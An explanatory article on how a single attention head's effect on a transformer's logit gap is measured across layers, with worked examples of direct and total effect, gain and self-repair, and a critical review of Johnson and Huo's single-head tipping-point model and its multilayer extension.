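# Do a transformer's many layers amplify or dilute what a single attention head does?

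## How does one attention head affect the predicted word?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that copy information from one place in the text to another, and a large model has thousands of them in total.

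Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, have traced some behaviours to one or two heads. But if a head is in layer 10 of a 40-layer model, thirty more layers process the data after it. Those layers may amplify a small effect from the head until it determines the predicted word, pass it on unchanged, or dilute it to almost nothing. A finding about one head matters much more if later layers amplify its effect than if they dilute it.

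### From text to probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, to get a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the token. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and uses vectors of 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

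Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every later component adds its output to it. The streams for all positions pass through the layers side by side (36 layers in gpt-oss-120b).

A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, itself a small neural network). The heads, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b, bring in information from other positions. The MLP then transforms each position's vector separately. In this model the MLP consists of 128 alternative networks, of which four run for any given token, but its place in the layer is the same. Heads and MLPs both compute something from a copy of the current stream and add the result back, so neither can overwrite what is already there.

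The copy they work from is a rescaled one. Streams vary a good deal in size, so a normalisation step brings each vector to a standard size before a component uses it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the common version, RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, σ is the vector's root-mean-square size, and G is a set of learned weights, one for each entry.

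After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax. These models are "decoder-only", which means that each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The prediction for the next word therefore comes from the stream at the last position.

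### What a head computes

From the normalised stream at each position, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a textbook treatment, glosses the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers, and the value as the information it has to pass on. The head compares the query at the current position i with the key at every available position j and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

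$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

The division by the square root of the key's length, d_k, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix, which turns it back into a vector as long as the residual stream:

$$a_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

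That vector is the head's whole contribution at position i. (In gpt-oss-120b a learned extra term in the denominator lets the weights add up to less than 1, so a head can contribute next to nothing.)

A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out this way of looking at transformers, stresses that the two operations are separable. This is easy to forget because attention weights are easier to plot than the vector the head adds.

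The head that attends most to a relevant phrase isn't always the one that most raises the logit of the right answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that both attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage where the right answer is the name "Yuki". One head gives those words an attention weight of 0.30, but its output adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The other gives them a weight of only 0.08, but its output raises that logit by 1.3.

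They also tested whether the difference matters in practice. On questions whose answer a model must infer from one sentence hidden in a long text, they disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and scored how well its answers overlapped with the correct ones. When they chose the heads by what each one writes towards the answer, the score fell from 0.401 to 0.000. When they used the best existing method based on attention patterns, it fell only to 0.292. Part of that gap came from other changes in how they scored heads, because a version of their method that used only attention weights lowered the score to 0.148. What a head writes is usually the better guide, but on one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found heads whose removal did more damage.

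### The final stream as a sum

Let x_l be the stream at one position after layer l, a_{l,h} the output of head h in that layer, and m_l the output of the layer's MLP. Then

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Standard code does not look like this. It strings the heads' results together and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this comes to the same thing as running every head alone and adding up the outputs. Apply the equation layer after layer, from the embedding x_0 to the last layer L, and the final stream is

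$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

In gpt-oss-120b, the sum after the last layer has 2,341 terms: one embedding, 2,304 head outputs and 36 MLP outputs. A vector that a head adds in layer 3 is still in the sum after layer 36, at full size, unless a later component removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

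The sum above describes the ordinary design, but a few recent designs do not use plain addition. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams, which a small matrix mixes at every layer. The matrix is constrained so that the mixing cannot enlarge the signal. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another design, Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs, with weights shaped by training. An early head's output may then contribute a lot to one layer's input and little to the next's. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

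### The logit gap

A logit on its own means little. Add 5 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. What matters is the difference between logits, so researchers usually pick two candidates, say a right answer A and a wrong answer B, and follow the logit gap:

$$g = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B)$$

The gap has a simple meaning in terms of probability. Softmax divides both candidates' scores by the same total, so the total drops out of their ratio, a cancellation that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) works through line by line:

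$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{\text{logit}(A)}}{e^{\text{logit}(B)}} = e^{g}$$

When the gap is 0, A and B are equally likely. A gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely, and a negative gap makes B more likely. The gap compares only A and B, so a third token can be more likely than both, even when A is 20 times as likely as B.

Because each logit is a product of the normalised stream with one token's unembedding vector, the gap is a product of that stream with the difference between two such vectors. In other words, it measures how far the stream points in one particular direction, the one that leads from B towards A. And since the stream is a sum, the gap is one too. Write u_A and u_B for the two unembedding vectors and c for the output of any component:

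$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma(x_L)} \sum_{c} \,(c\,G)\cdot(u_A - u_B)$$

Each head gets a number that is positive if its output favours A and negative if it favours B. The number can be negative even when A is the correct answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) reports two late heads that consistently lowered the model's confidence in the correct token.

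However, every component affects σ, the size of the whole final stream, so a head whose output favours neither candidate can still shrink the gap by making the stream larger. McGrath and colleagues deal with this by holding σ at its value from the actual run, which makes the sum exact for that run. The sum does not give the gap that the model would have produced without the head, because removing the head would also have changed σ.

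### A worked example

In a simplified example, a model reads "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Rome. Anna's home city is", and the candidates for the next word are Oslo and Rome. The residual stream has only two numbers, the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for Oslo and (0, 1) for Rome, and the learned weights G equal 1.

Suppose the stream at the last position is (1, 7) before the head acts. Its size σ is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the normalised stream is (0.2, 1.4) and the gap is 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2. Rome is ahead by odds of e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1.

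Now the head acts. Its query matches the key at "Oslo" with a score of 1.1 and the key at "Rome" with a score of 0 (leave the other positions out). Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, the weights come to 0.75 and 0.25. Let the value and output matrices turn the "Oslo" position into (12, −12) and the "Rome" position into (−12, 12). The head's output is then

0.75 × (12, −12) + 0.25 × (−12, 12) = (6, −6)

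and the new stream is (1, 7) + (6, −6) = (7, 1). Its size is again 5, the normalised stream is (1.4, 0.2), and the gap is +1.2. Oslo now leads by 3.3 to 1. The head's own share of the gap is (6 + 6)/5 = 2.4, which is just the distance from −1.2 to +1.2.

The head could have changed the predicted word with a weaker effect. With a weight of 0.625 on "Oslo", it would have written (3, −3), leaving the stream at (4, 4) and the two cities tied. Near that weight, a slight shift in attention changes which city is more likely, although the probabilities change smoothly.

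### Two routes to the output

The example leaves out the layers between the head and the unembedding, so it shows only the head's direct effect, which is what its vector contributes to the final gap by staying in the sum. The head can also change what later heads and MLPs write, because they read a stream that now contains its output. The total effect is the change in the logits from both routes together.

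Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts the split into one line. Leave normalisation aside, let a be the head's output, W_U the unembedding and R(a) everything that the model computes afterwards:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Computing the first term takes one multiplication. The second term includes the rest of the network, and much of R(a) would be there whatever the head did. Finding the part due to the head requires running the model again with the head altered and comparing the outputs.

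An earlier head's output can affect a later head in three ways, because the later head computes its queries, keys and values from the stream. Neel Nanda illustrates these in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in". An earlier component can record at "in" that a place name should come next, and this becomes part of the query. Another can mark "Tower" as the end of a proper name, which makes its key easier to match. If the stream at "Tower" already contains the fact that the tower is in Paris, a later head can move that fact to "in" as part of the value. Changes to the query or key affect where the later head looks, while changes to the value affect what it moves. The earlier head's output also affects MLPs, and because they are nonlinear, doubling their input doesn't necessarily double their output.

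Some heads can affect the next word only by the second route. The next word depends on the stream at the last position, so a head that writes at an earlier position can affect the output only if a later head reads its vector. The Oslo example relied on such a head. "Oslo" could match a query about Anna only because an earlier head had copied Anna's name to that position, and that head added nothing directly to the stream at the last position.

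The earlier a head sits, the more of the network lies along the second route. In gpt-oss-120b, 2,240 heads and 36 MLPs can respond to a head in the first layer, but only one MLP can respond to a head in the last layer. A score that counts only the direct route should therefore be least reliable for early heads, though it can mislead even in models where such scores favour late heads. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking of heads, which counts only the direct route, with a ranking from a causal test of each head. In Qwen3-8B, the two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads.

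A later layer can strengthen or cancel a head's effect. Suppose that an MLP follows the head in the example, and that it would have written nothing had the stream stayed at (1, 7). If it responds to (7, 1) by writing (0, −2), the stream becomes (7, −1), the gap rises to 1.6, and Oslo leads by 5 to 1. If it writes (−3, 3) instead, the stream becomes (4, 4) and Oslo loses its lead, even though the head has done the same thing in both cases. After dozens of layers rather than one MLP, how much of the head's effect on the gap remains, and can it be larger than it was at first?

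## What does it mean for depth to amplify or dilute a head?

Whether later layers amplify a head's effect depends on what one measures, and researchers use "amplify" for more than one thing. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, suggested that a sudden change inside one attention head "could get amplified and/or synchronized" by its connections to other heads. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) also used "amplification" for growth in the gap between an undesirable and a desirable answer, which they reported grew 405-fold with depth inside Pythia-12B, an open model with 36 layers.

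The 2025 suggestion is about one head's effect on the rest of the model. The 405-fold figure describes a gap that every head and MLP contributes to, and that gap could be just as large if any given head did nothing.

At least four quantities can rise or fall with depth: the raw gap, the gap relative to the length of the residual stream, the head's share of the gap, and the head's total effect relative to its direct effect. They can move in opposite directions. In a made-up example, D is an undesired next token and B is a desired one. Neither token is favoured until a head in layer 3 writes a vector that moves the gap by 0.5 towards D. The stream's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is then 10. After the last layer, the gap is 4 and the length is 50.

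### Growth of the gap

Write w for the direction in the stream that leads from B to D. It is the difference between the two unembedding vectors, u_D − u_B, with each entry multiplied by the matching learned weight in G. The raw gap after layer l is

$$g^{\text{raw}}_l = x_l \cdot w$$

In the example it rises from 0.5 to 4, which is 8-fold growth.

The raw gap also grows when the stream merely gets longer. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that has attention but no MLPs or normalisation, and whose heads pass on what they read unchanged. If every position in that model attends only to itself, each layer adds a copy of the stream to itself, which doubles the raw gap. Ten layers multiply the gap by 1,024 without doing anything to favour D over B.

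Dividing by the length of the stream removes this kind of growth:

$$g^{\text{adj}}_l = \frac{x_l \cdot w}{\lVert x_l \rVert}$$

In the doubling model, the length-adjusted gap never changes. In the example, it grows only 1.6-fold, from 0.5/10 = 0.05 to 4/50 = 0.08.

The length-adjusted gap is closer to what determines the prediction, because the model normalises the stream before the unembedding. RMSNorm divides the stream by σ, which is the stream's length divided by √d, where d is the number of entries. Suppose the stream in the example has 2,500 entries. Then σ is 50/50 = 1 after the last layer, the logit gap is 4, and D is about 55 times as likely as B. If the model had gone straight from layer 3 to the final normalisation and unembedding, σ would have been 0.2 and the logit gap 2.5, making D about 12 times as likely as B. The thirty or so layers in between make D a stronger favourite,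 but by much less than the 8-fold growth suggests.

Dividing by the length never changes the sign, so the same candidate still leads. But it changes any comparison between layers, and in real models the correction is large. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the stream in Llama 3.1 70B lengthens rapidly with depth (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025).

The 405-fold figure is growth in a raw gap, because Johnson and Huo took their dot products with vectors at full length. They also compared two groups of phrases, which they call basins, rather than two tokens. An average vector represents each basin, and they recomputed both averages at every layer, so the direction from B to D changed with depth as well. Their gap is a product of three factors:

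$$C_l \cdot (D_l - B_l) = \lVert C_l \rVert \; \lVert D_l - B_l \rVert \; \cos\theta_l$$

C_l is the average of the stream over the tokens of the conversation, and θ_l is the angle between C_l and the direction from B to D. The product can grow because the stream gets longer, because the two averages move apart, or because the stream turns towards D. Dividing by the length of C_l removes only the first factor.

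### The head's share

If a is the head's output, its share of the gap after layer l is

$$s_l = \frac{a \cdot w}{x_l \cdot w}$$

In the example, the head's share is 100% after layer 3 because its 0.5 is the whole gap. By the end of the last layer, other components have added 3.5 in the same direction, so the share is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. By this measure depth has diluted the head, although both measures of the gap show amplification.

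The word "share" is a little misleading, because contributions can have opposite signs. In the Oslo example, the head contributed 2.4 to a final gap of 1.2, a share of 200%, because the rest of the stream contributed −1.2, in favour of Rome. The share grows very large as the gap approaches zero and is undefined at zero, so it is a poor tool for studying sudden changes of output, which happen where the gap crosses zero.

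The share also doesn't show whether the other components wrote their 3.5 because of the head or would have written it anyway.

### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues define a component's effects by what happens when a researcher replaces its output a with some other vector ã. The replacement might be zeros, the head's average output, or its output on a different prompt. For the total effect, every later component recomputes its own output from the altered stream. Applied to the gap, the definition is

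$$TE = g(\text{output} = \tilde a) - g(\text{output} = a)$$

For the direct effect, all other components and the normalisation factor σ keep their values from the original run, which gives

$$DE = \frac{(\tilde a - a)\cdot w}{\sigma(x_L)}$$

(They worked with the logit of the likeliest token minus the average of all logits. For a gap between two tokens the average cancels, so there is no need to subtract it.)

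When the replacement is zero, the direct effect is the negative of

$$DLA(a) = \frac{a \cdot w}{\sigma(x_L)}$$

which is the head's own term in the sum for the final gap. Computing this term for each component is called direct logit attribution. In the example σ is 1, so the head's attribution is 0.5 and the direct effect of removing it is −0.5.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), a study of wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical working, uses "amplifier" in another sense, based on direct logit attribution. It calls a layer an amplifier if its MLP's attribution favours whichever sign the model goes on to write. One example is layer 79, at the end of Llama-3.3-70B. When the model wrongly wrote a plus while working out a determinant, this layer's MLP had pushed towards plus by 2.99 logits on average, and when the model wrote a minus, it had pushed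 towards minus. The paper calls a layer a stamp if it favours one fixed sign whatever the model writes, as layer 75 of Qwen-2.5-72B does with minus. An amplifier in this sense agrees with the sign the model writes, but it need not be responding to any particular earlier head, because the attribution comes from a run without changes to any head.

### Gain

The fourth quantity compares the two effects directly:

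$$\text{gain} = \frac{TE}{DE}$$

A gain of 1 means the later layers, on balance, leave the head's direct effect unchanged. Above 1 they amplify it, between 0 and 1 they damp it, and below 0 they reverse it.

Suppose removing the head in the example lowers the final gap by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The gain is then 1.5/0.5 = 3. Losing the head's own vector accounts for 0.5 of the drop, and later components account for the other 1.0 because they write less towards D without the head. If removing the head lowers the gap by only 0.2, the gain is 0.4.

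Amplification and dilution can occur in the same model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It measures the total effect of each of the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the right answer. The top two had much smaller total effects than direct effects, so their gain was below 1. A head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly through later heads, so its gain was well above 1.

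Rushing and Nanda (2024) make the same comparison by subtraction in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. In their example, which has the same numbers as the second case above, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.2. They call the 0.3 difference self-repair, because later components make up for that part of the loss.

A gain of 0.4 is compatible with different behavior in the later components before the head was removed. A later MLP may have been responding to the head's 0.5 by writing −0.3, and stopped when the head was gone. In that case the model had already cancelled most of the head's contribution in the original run. Or a later head may have been inactive and written 0.3 only after the removal, in which case the full 0.5 had reached the output. McGrath and colleagues show with a two-term toy model that either mechanism, at full strength,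 reduces the total effect to zero.

Gema and colleagues found this ambiguity in Gemma-3-12B. Several heads in the first layer scored high on direct contribution to the right answer, but a causal test that altered one head at a time did not pick them out. The team could not tell whether later components had cancelled what these heads wrote or parallel routes had compensated for the change during the test.

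The value of the gain also depends on choices made in the experiment. One is whether the final normalisation may respond, as it does in an ordinary rerun. Rushing and Nanda work out what this does to a head with nothing after it except the normalisation. If σ is the original factor and σ′ the factor after the change, then

$$TE = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) g + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, DE$$

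Suppose the final gap is 4, the direct effect is −0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream by about 2%, so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The total effect is then 0.08 − 0.51 = −0.43, and the gain is 0.86. The gain is below 1 because dividing by a smaller number enlarges the rest of the gap, not because any later head or MLP has done anything.

The choice of replacement vector also matters. Using zeros, Rushing and Nanda found cases in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M where removing a head that favoured the right token raised that token's logit. The normalisation alone made the gain negative. *Successor Heads* (2023), a paper about heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", shows a smaller effect of the replacement choice. Continuing a sequence accounted for 33% of one head's behaviour by direct effect and 30% by total effect when the replacement came from other text, and 27% by total effect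 when the replacement was the head's average output.

Gain may also depend on the size of the change. Later components are nonlinear, so removing a head and halving its output can give different gains.

### When gain is meaningless

The gain is useless when its denominator, the direct effect, is close to zero. If removing a head lowers the gap by 0.3, a direct effect of −0.001 gives a gain of 300, while a direct effect of +0.001 gives a gain of −300. The head does practically the same thing in both cases, but a negligible difference in its direct effect changes the result from enormous amplification to enormous reversal.

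This is true of many early heads. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. For heads that write only at earlier token positions, like the one that copied Anna's name in the Oslo example, the direct effect is exactly zero and the gain is undefined. It would be wrong to say that later components amplify such a head's output, but we can still report its total effect in logits.

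Averaging makes the problem worse, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects can dominate the mean. Rushing and Nanda had this problem when they expressed self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect, so they kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect and limited each token's fraction to between 0 and 100%. By this method, the final normalisation made up for roughly 30% of the direct effect on average. They warn that this average could also mean that the normalisation made up for all of the direct effect or more on 30% of tokens. Where direct effects are small or vary in sign, it is safer to report both the direct and total effects than their ratio.

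Not every experiment that alters part of a model measures gain. Csordás and colleagues skip a whole layer s and record how much each later layer l changes what it writes:

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Here c_l is what layer l adds to the stream in the original run, and c̄_l is what it adds when layer s is missing. This measures how strongly later layers depend on an earlier one. But a length is never negative, so a large value could mean the later layer was reinforcing the earlier one, cancelling it, or writing something unrelated to the two candidates.

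### Why a growing gap is not enough

In the example, the raw gap grew 8-fold whether the gain was 3 or 0.4. With a gain of 3, the final gap without the head is 2.5, so most of the growth would have happened anyway. With a gain of 0.4, it is 3.8, so the head hardly matters. The growth factor would equal the gain only if removing the head's 0.5 reduced the final gap to zero.

The gap can also shrink with depth while later layers amplify the head's effect. Suppose that other components push towards B and the final gap is only 0.3, less than the 0.5 that the head wrote. If the gap without the head would have been −1.2, meaning the model would have favoured B, then the head raised the final gap by 1.5 and the gain is again 3.

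A growing gap therefore doesn't show that later layers amplified any one head's mechanism. Comparing prompts doesn't show this either. Huo and Johnson stress that the gap in Pythia-12B grew far more for contested questions than for a plain factual one, but this shows only that the growth depends on the prompt. To show that it depends on a particular head, one has to change that head's output and measure how much the final gap changes.

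## How can one head tip the output, and what do more layers do to it?

Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a way for a single attention head to switch a model's output from desirable to undesirable content partway through a reply. They began in April 2025 with *Capturing AI's Attention* (Huo and Johnson, 2025), which describes the head in terms of physics and treats each token's vector as a spin, the small magnet of statistical mechanics. Later that month they derived a formula for when the switch happens.

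The formula gives n*, the number of desirable outputs (B) before the first undesirable one (D). Each letter can stand for a single token or for the average vector of a basin.

### The one-head formula

The model has one head and no MLP or normalisation. The head's query, key, value and output matrices are all identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so the head compares token vectors directly and averages them. The next output is whichever candidate has the largest dot product with that average. The model appends it to the input and runs the head again.

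Suppose the prompt is a single token, A, and the head has already produced k copies of B. The newest B supplies the query. Leaving out the usual division by the square root of the key's length, its score is A·B against the prompt and B·B against each B. The head's averaged vector is therefore

$$r = \frac{e^{A\cdot B}\,A + k\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B}{e^{A\cdot B} + k\,e^{B\cdot B}}$$

To see which candidate wins, take the dot product of r with the direction from B to D:

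$$x = r\cdot(D-B)$$

If x is negative the next output is B, and if it is positive the next output is D. (This is the raw gap, except that fixed vectors stand for the two candidates.) The denominator of r is always positive, so the sign of x depends only on

$$e^{A\cdot B}\,A\cdot(D-B) \;+\; k\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B\cdot(D-B)$$

The first term is the prompt's contribution, which is negative if the prompt favours B. The second term grows by the same amount with every new B. If B·D is larger than B·B, that amount is positive, and each B that the head produces moves the next choice closer to D. Setting the sum to zero and solving for k gives the tipping point:

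$$n^* = \frac{A\cdot(B-D)}{B\cdot(D-B)}\;e^{A\cdot B - B\cdot B}$$

rounded up to a whole number.

B can match D better than it matches itself because a dot product depends on length as well as direction. B·D exceeds B·B when D extends further along B's direction than B does, which requires D to be longer than B. If all candidates had the same length, B·D could never exceed B·B, and the output could not start with B and tip to D later.

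Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. The prompt favours B by 0.143, and each B favours D by 0.038. Then

$$n^* = \frac{0.143}{0.038}\times e^{0.314-0.672} \approx 3.79\times 0.70 \approx 2.65$$

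which rounds up to 3. The head's weight on the prompt falls from 1 to 0.41, 0.26 and 0.19 as the first three Bs arrive, and x goes from −0.143 to −0.037, −0.009 and +0.004. The fourth output is therefore D. Since D·D is larger still, at 1.0, each D favours another D, and the output continues as ABBBDDD.

In the equations, x changes smoothly as the prompt's weight shrinks and the total weight on the Bs grows. The output jumps only because the model always takes the top candidate, a rule called greedy decoding. This differs from Johnson and Huo's description in April of attention spreading so thin that it suddenly snaps. With ordinary sampling from the softmax probabilities, an x of 0.004 would make D only 0.4% more likely than B, too small a difference for anyone to notice a tip. Real models have much larger dot products, so their switches can be sharper.

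The formula has two other outcomes. If the prompt favours D, the first output is D and n* is 0. If the prompt favours B and B·D is smaller than B·B, each new B strengthens that preference, and the output never tips to D.

For longer prompts, the numerator becomes a sum over the prompt's tokens. If the prompt is two As and two Cs, with C at right angles to both B and D, the Cs make no difference and the second A doubles the estimate to 5.3, so the tip comes after six Bs. Johnson and Huo assumed that polite words are roughly at right angles to the subject of the reply, and concluded that "please" and "thank you" should have a negligible effect on tipping.

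Small details of the setup can change when the output tips. These vectors have a third entry, which is zero, so standard attention would divide their dot products by √3. With that division, the estimate rises to 3.08, the figure Huo and Johnson give for their own example, and the head produces four Bs before the first D.

### Adding layers

In July 2026, Huo and Johnson extended the formula to any number of layers. Each layer of their simplified model has one head with identity matrices and a skip connection, which adds the head's output to the existing vector, as in a real transformer. After t layers, each position's vector is a mixture of A and B whose coefficients add up to 2^t, because each layer doubles the sum by adding an average of the vectors to the existing one.

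Let p be A's share of the mixture at the last position. Then

$$x = 2^t\,\big[\,p\,A\cdot(D-B) + (1-p)\,B\cdot(D-B)\,\big]$$

and D wins once p falls below the critical value

$$p^* = \frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)} = \frac{0.0377}{0.1806} \approx 0.209$$

This threshold is the same at every depth. Extra layers matter only because they change how quickly the prompt's share falls as the Bs accumulate.

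With a bare head, p is the head's weight on A. With a skip connection, the layer adds the head's output to the newest position, which starts as pure B, so the prompt's share is half of what it would have been. After one B, the share is 0.206 instead of 0.411. This is just below the threshold, so the output tips.

A second layer partly reverses this. From the equations for the stack, the prompt's share at position n after layer t is

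$$p_n^{(t)} = \tfrac12\Big(p_n^{(t-1)} + \sum_{j\le n}\alpha_{nj}\,p_j^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

where α_nj is the weight that position n gives to position j. The new share is the average of the old share and the shares at the positions the head reads from. Earlier positions contain more of the prompt, and the first contains nothing else, because it can read only itself. Reading from them therefore puts prompt content back into the last position. (Huo and Johnson prove that the raw amount of A rises with every layer. That alone would not delay tipping, since the total doubles as well, but here the share rises too.)

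Applying the threshold to the example's vectors gives these values for the prompt's share:

| | After 1 B | After 2 Bs | After 3 Bs | Bs before the first D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare head, no skip connection | 0.411 | 0.259 | 0.189 | 3 |
| 1 layer | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.094 | 1 |
| 2 layers | 0.317 | 0.209 | 0.159 | 2 (nearly a tie) |
| 3 layers | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.186 | 3 |
| 5 layers | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 3 |
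| 20 layers | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 3 |

The first few layers delay the tip, and later layers have no further effect on it. Huo and Johnson found the same in simulations, where about five effective layers were enough to reproduce stacks of up to 20 layers.

In this example, the answer is three Bs with either a bare head or twenty layers, so the extra layers don't change the timing. The raw gap x after three Bs is more than 600,000 times as large with twenty layers, because the stream doubles at every layer. But as a fraction of the total, 2^t, D's lead shrinks from 0.0036 to 0.0022.

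### Sharp and spread-out attention

The delay levels off because the vectors get longer. Longer vectors have larger dot products, and softmax turns larger differences between scores into more uneven weights. After a few layers, each position attends almost entirely to itself, and every further layer only doubles its vector. Huo and Johnson call this the low-disorder limit. By disorder they mean the entropy of a position's attention weights, which is zero when all the weight is on one token and highest when the weight is spread evenly. The input determines the weights without any randomness.

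In the high-disorder limit, attention spreads evenly over all available positions. One way to approach this limit in the model is to halve the stream after every layer, which stops the vectors from lengthening. Each position keeps reading from the first position, and the prompt's share rises with every layer. As the number of layers increases, n* grows without bound. So once the model has one layer with a skip connection, further layers either delay the tip or leave it where it is.

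To find out which limit real models resemble, Huo and Johnson measured attention entropy in GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019, on 360 prompts. Attention became more concentrated with depth, except in the last layer. They found similar patterns in Pythia-160M and in larger versions of GPT-2 with up to 48 layers. The vectors' growing length can't be the direct cause, because GPT-2 normalises the stream before each attention step. They attribute the concentration to the learned weights and the MLPs. When they removed the MLPs but kept normalisation, attention stayed spread out.

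They then took each layer in turn, made each token attend only to itself in every head of that layer, and generated 60 tokens by greedy decoding. They compared the lengths of the repeating cycles in this text with those from the intact model. Changing a low-disorder layer made the least difference, while changing a high-disorder layer often reduced the output to one repeated token.

This result fits the idea that some layers do little mixing, but it is partly unsurprising, because forcing a layer's heads to attend to their own positions changes little if they mostly do so already. Low disorder can also mean that a head attends to one other position, in which case the replacement does change the head's behavior. The experiment measured repetition, so it does not show whether these layers delay or hasten a switch from desirable to undesirable content.

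### The argument from clustering

In August 2025, before they had the multilayer threshold, Johnson and Huo argued that depth makes tipping more likely. They followed the example's vectors through ten simulated layers with skip connections, normalisation and non-identity matrices. A, B and D moved closer together, while a fourth vector, C, moved away from them. They reasoned that even if D starts far from the prompt and B, it may be close to both by the last layer, in an arrangement like the one where a single head tips.

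To extend this to many tokens, they borrowed a theory of groups that merge and break apart. Two tokens are linked when their vectors are closer than some threshold, and linked tokens form clusters. Layers play the role of time. If merging dominates, a giant cluster containing both good and bad content forms at about layer

$$L_c \approx \frac{N}{2\bar F}$$

where N is the number of tokens and F̄ is the average interaction between pairs of tokens, based on their dot products. Amplification requires L_c to be smaller than the model's number of layers. Interviewed by Hunter (2025), in *The physics of AI hallucination*, Johnson said that clustering can make tipping "much more likely by the time the final layer is reached".

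Johnson and Huo expected large commercial models to meet this condition because they have many layers. But the condition also depends on prompt length and F̄. With 1,000 tokens and 36 layers, F̄ would have to exceed about 14. They also listed large numbers of prompt tokens among the causes of amplification, although in the formula a longer prompt pushes the onset to a later layer unless F̄ rises with it. They acknowledged that clusters also break apart, which works against amplification.

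The clustering argument could be consistent with the July 2026 result that extra layers delay tipping, since the two concern different steps. In the July model, A, B and D are fixed, and the calculation gives the point at which the output switches. The clustering argument lets those vectors move and suggests that layers create the conditions for a switch. More layers might therefore both help create those conditions and delay the switch.

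However, a delayed tip requires D to end up longer than B and to reach further in B's direction, and moving D closer to B doesn't guarantee that. If D moved all the way onto B, x would be zero whatever the head did. In the July model, clustering can even prevent tipping. At the high-disorder limit, the vectors at all positions gather around the prompt, and since the prompt favours B, D falls further behind.

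The group's later measurement in Pythia-12B also complicates this account, because the tokens merged in the middle layers but had separated into B and D groups by the last one. Clusters inside a model need not affect its output. *Part 1* of a LessWrong series on token clusters in trained transformers treats their effect on predictions as a separate question.

*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026, PNAS Nexus) still combines the two ideas. Its abstract states that multilayer processing "does not wash out this single-head mechanism — it amplifies it". The evidence it gives is that gaps grow with depth and that layers bring the competing basins into a shared subspace. Neither the threshold nor the clustering argument shows that a particular head's effect on the final gap grows.

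### Does tipping survive in a full transformer?

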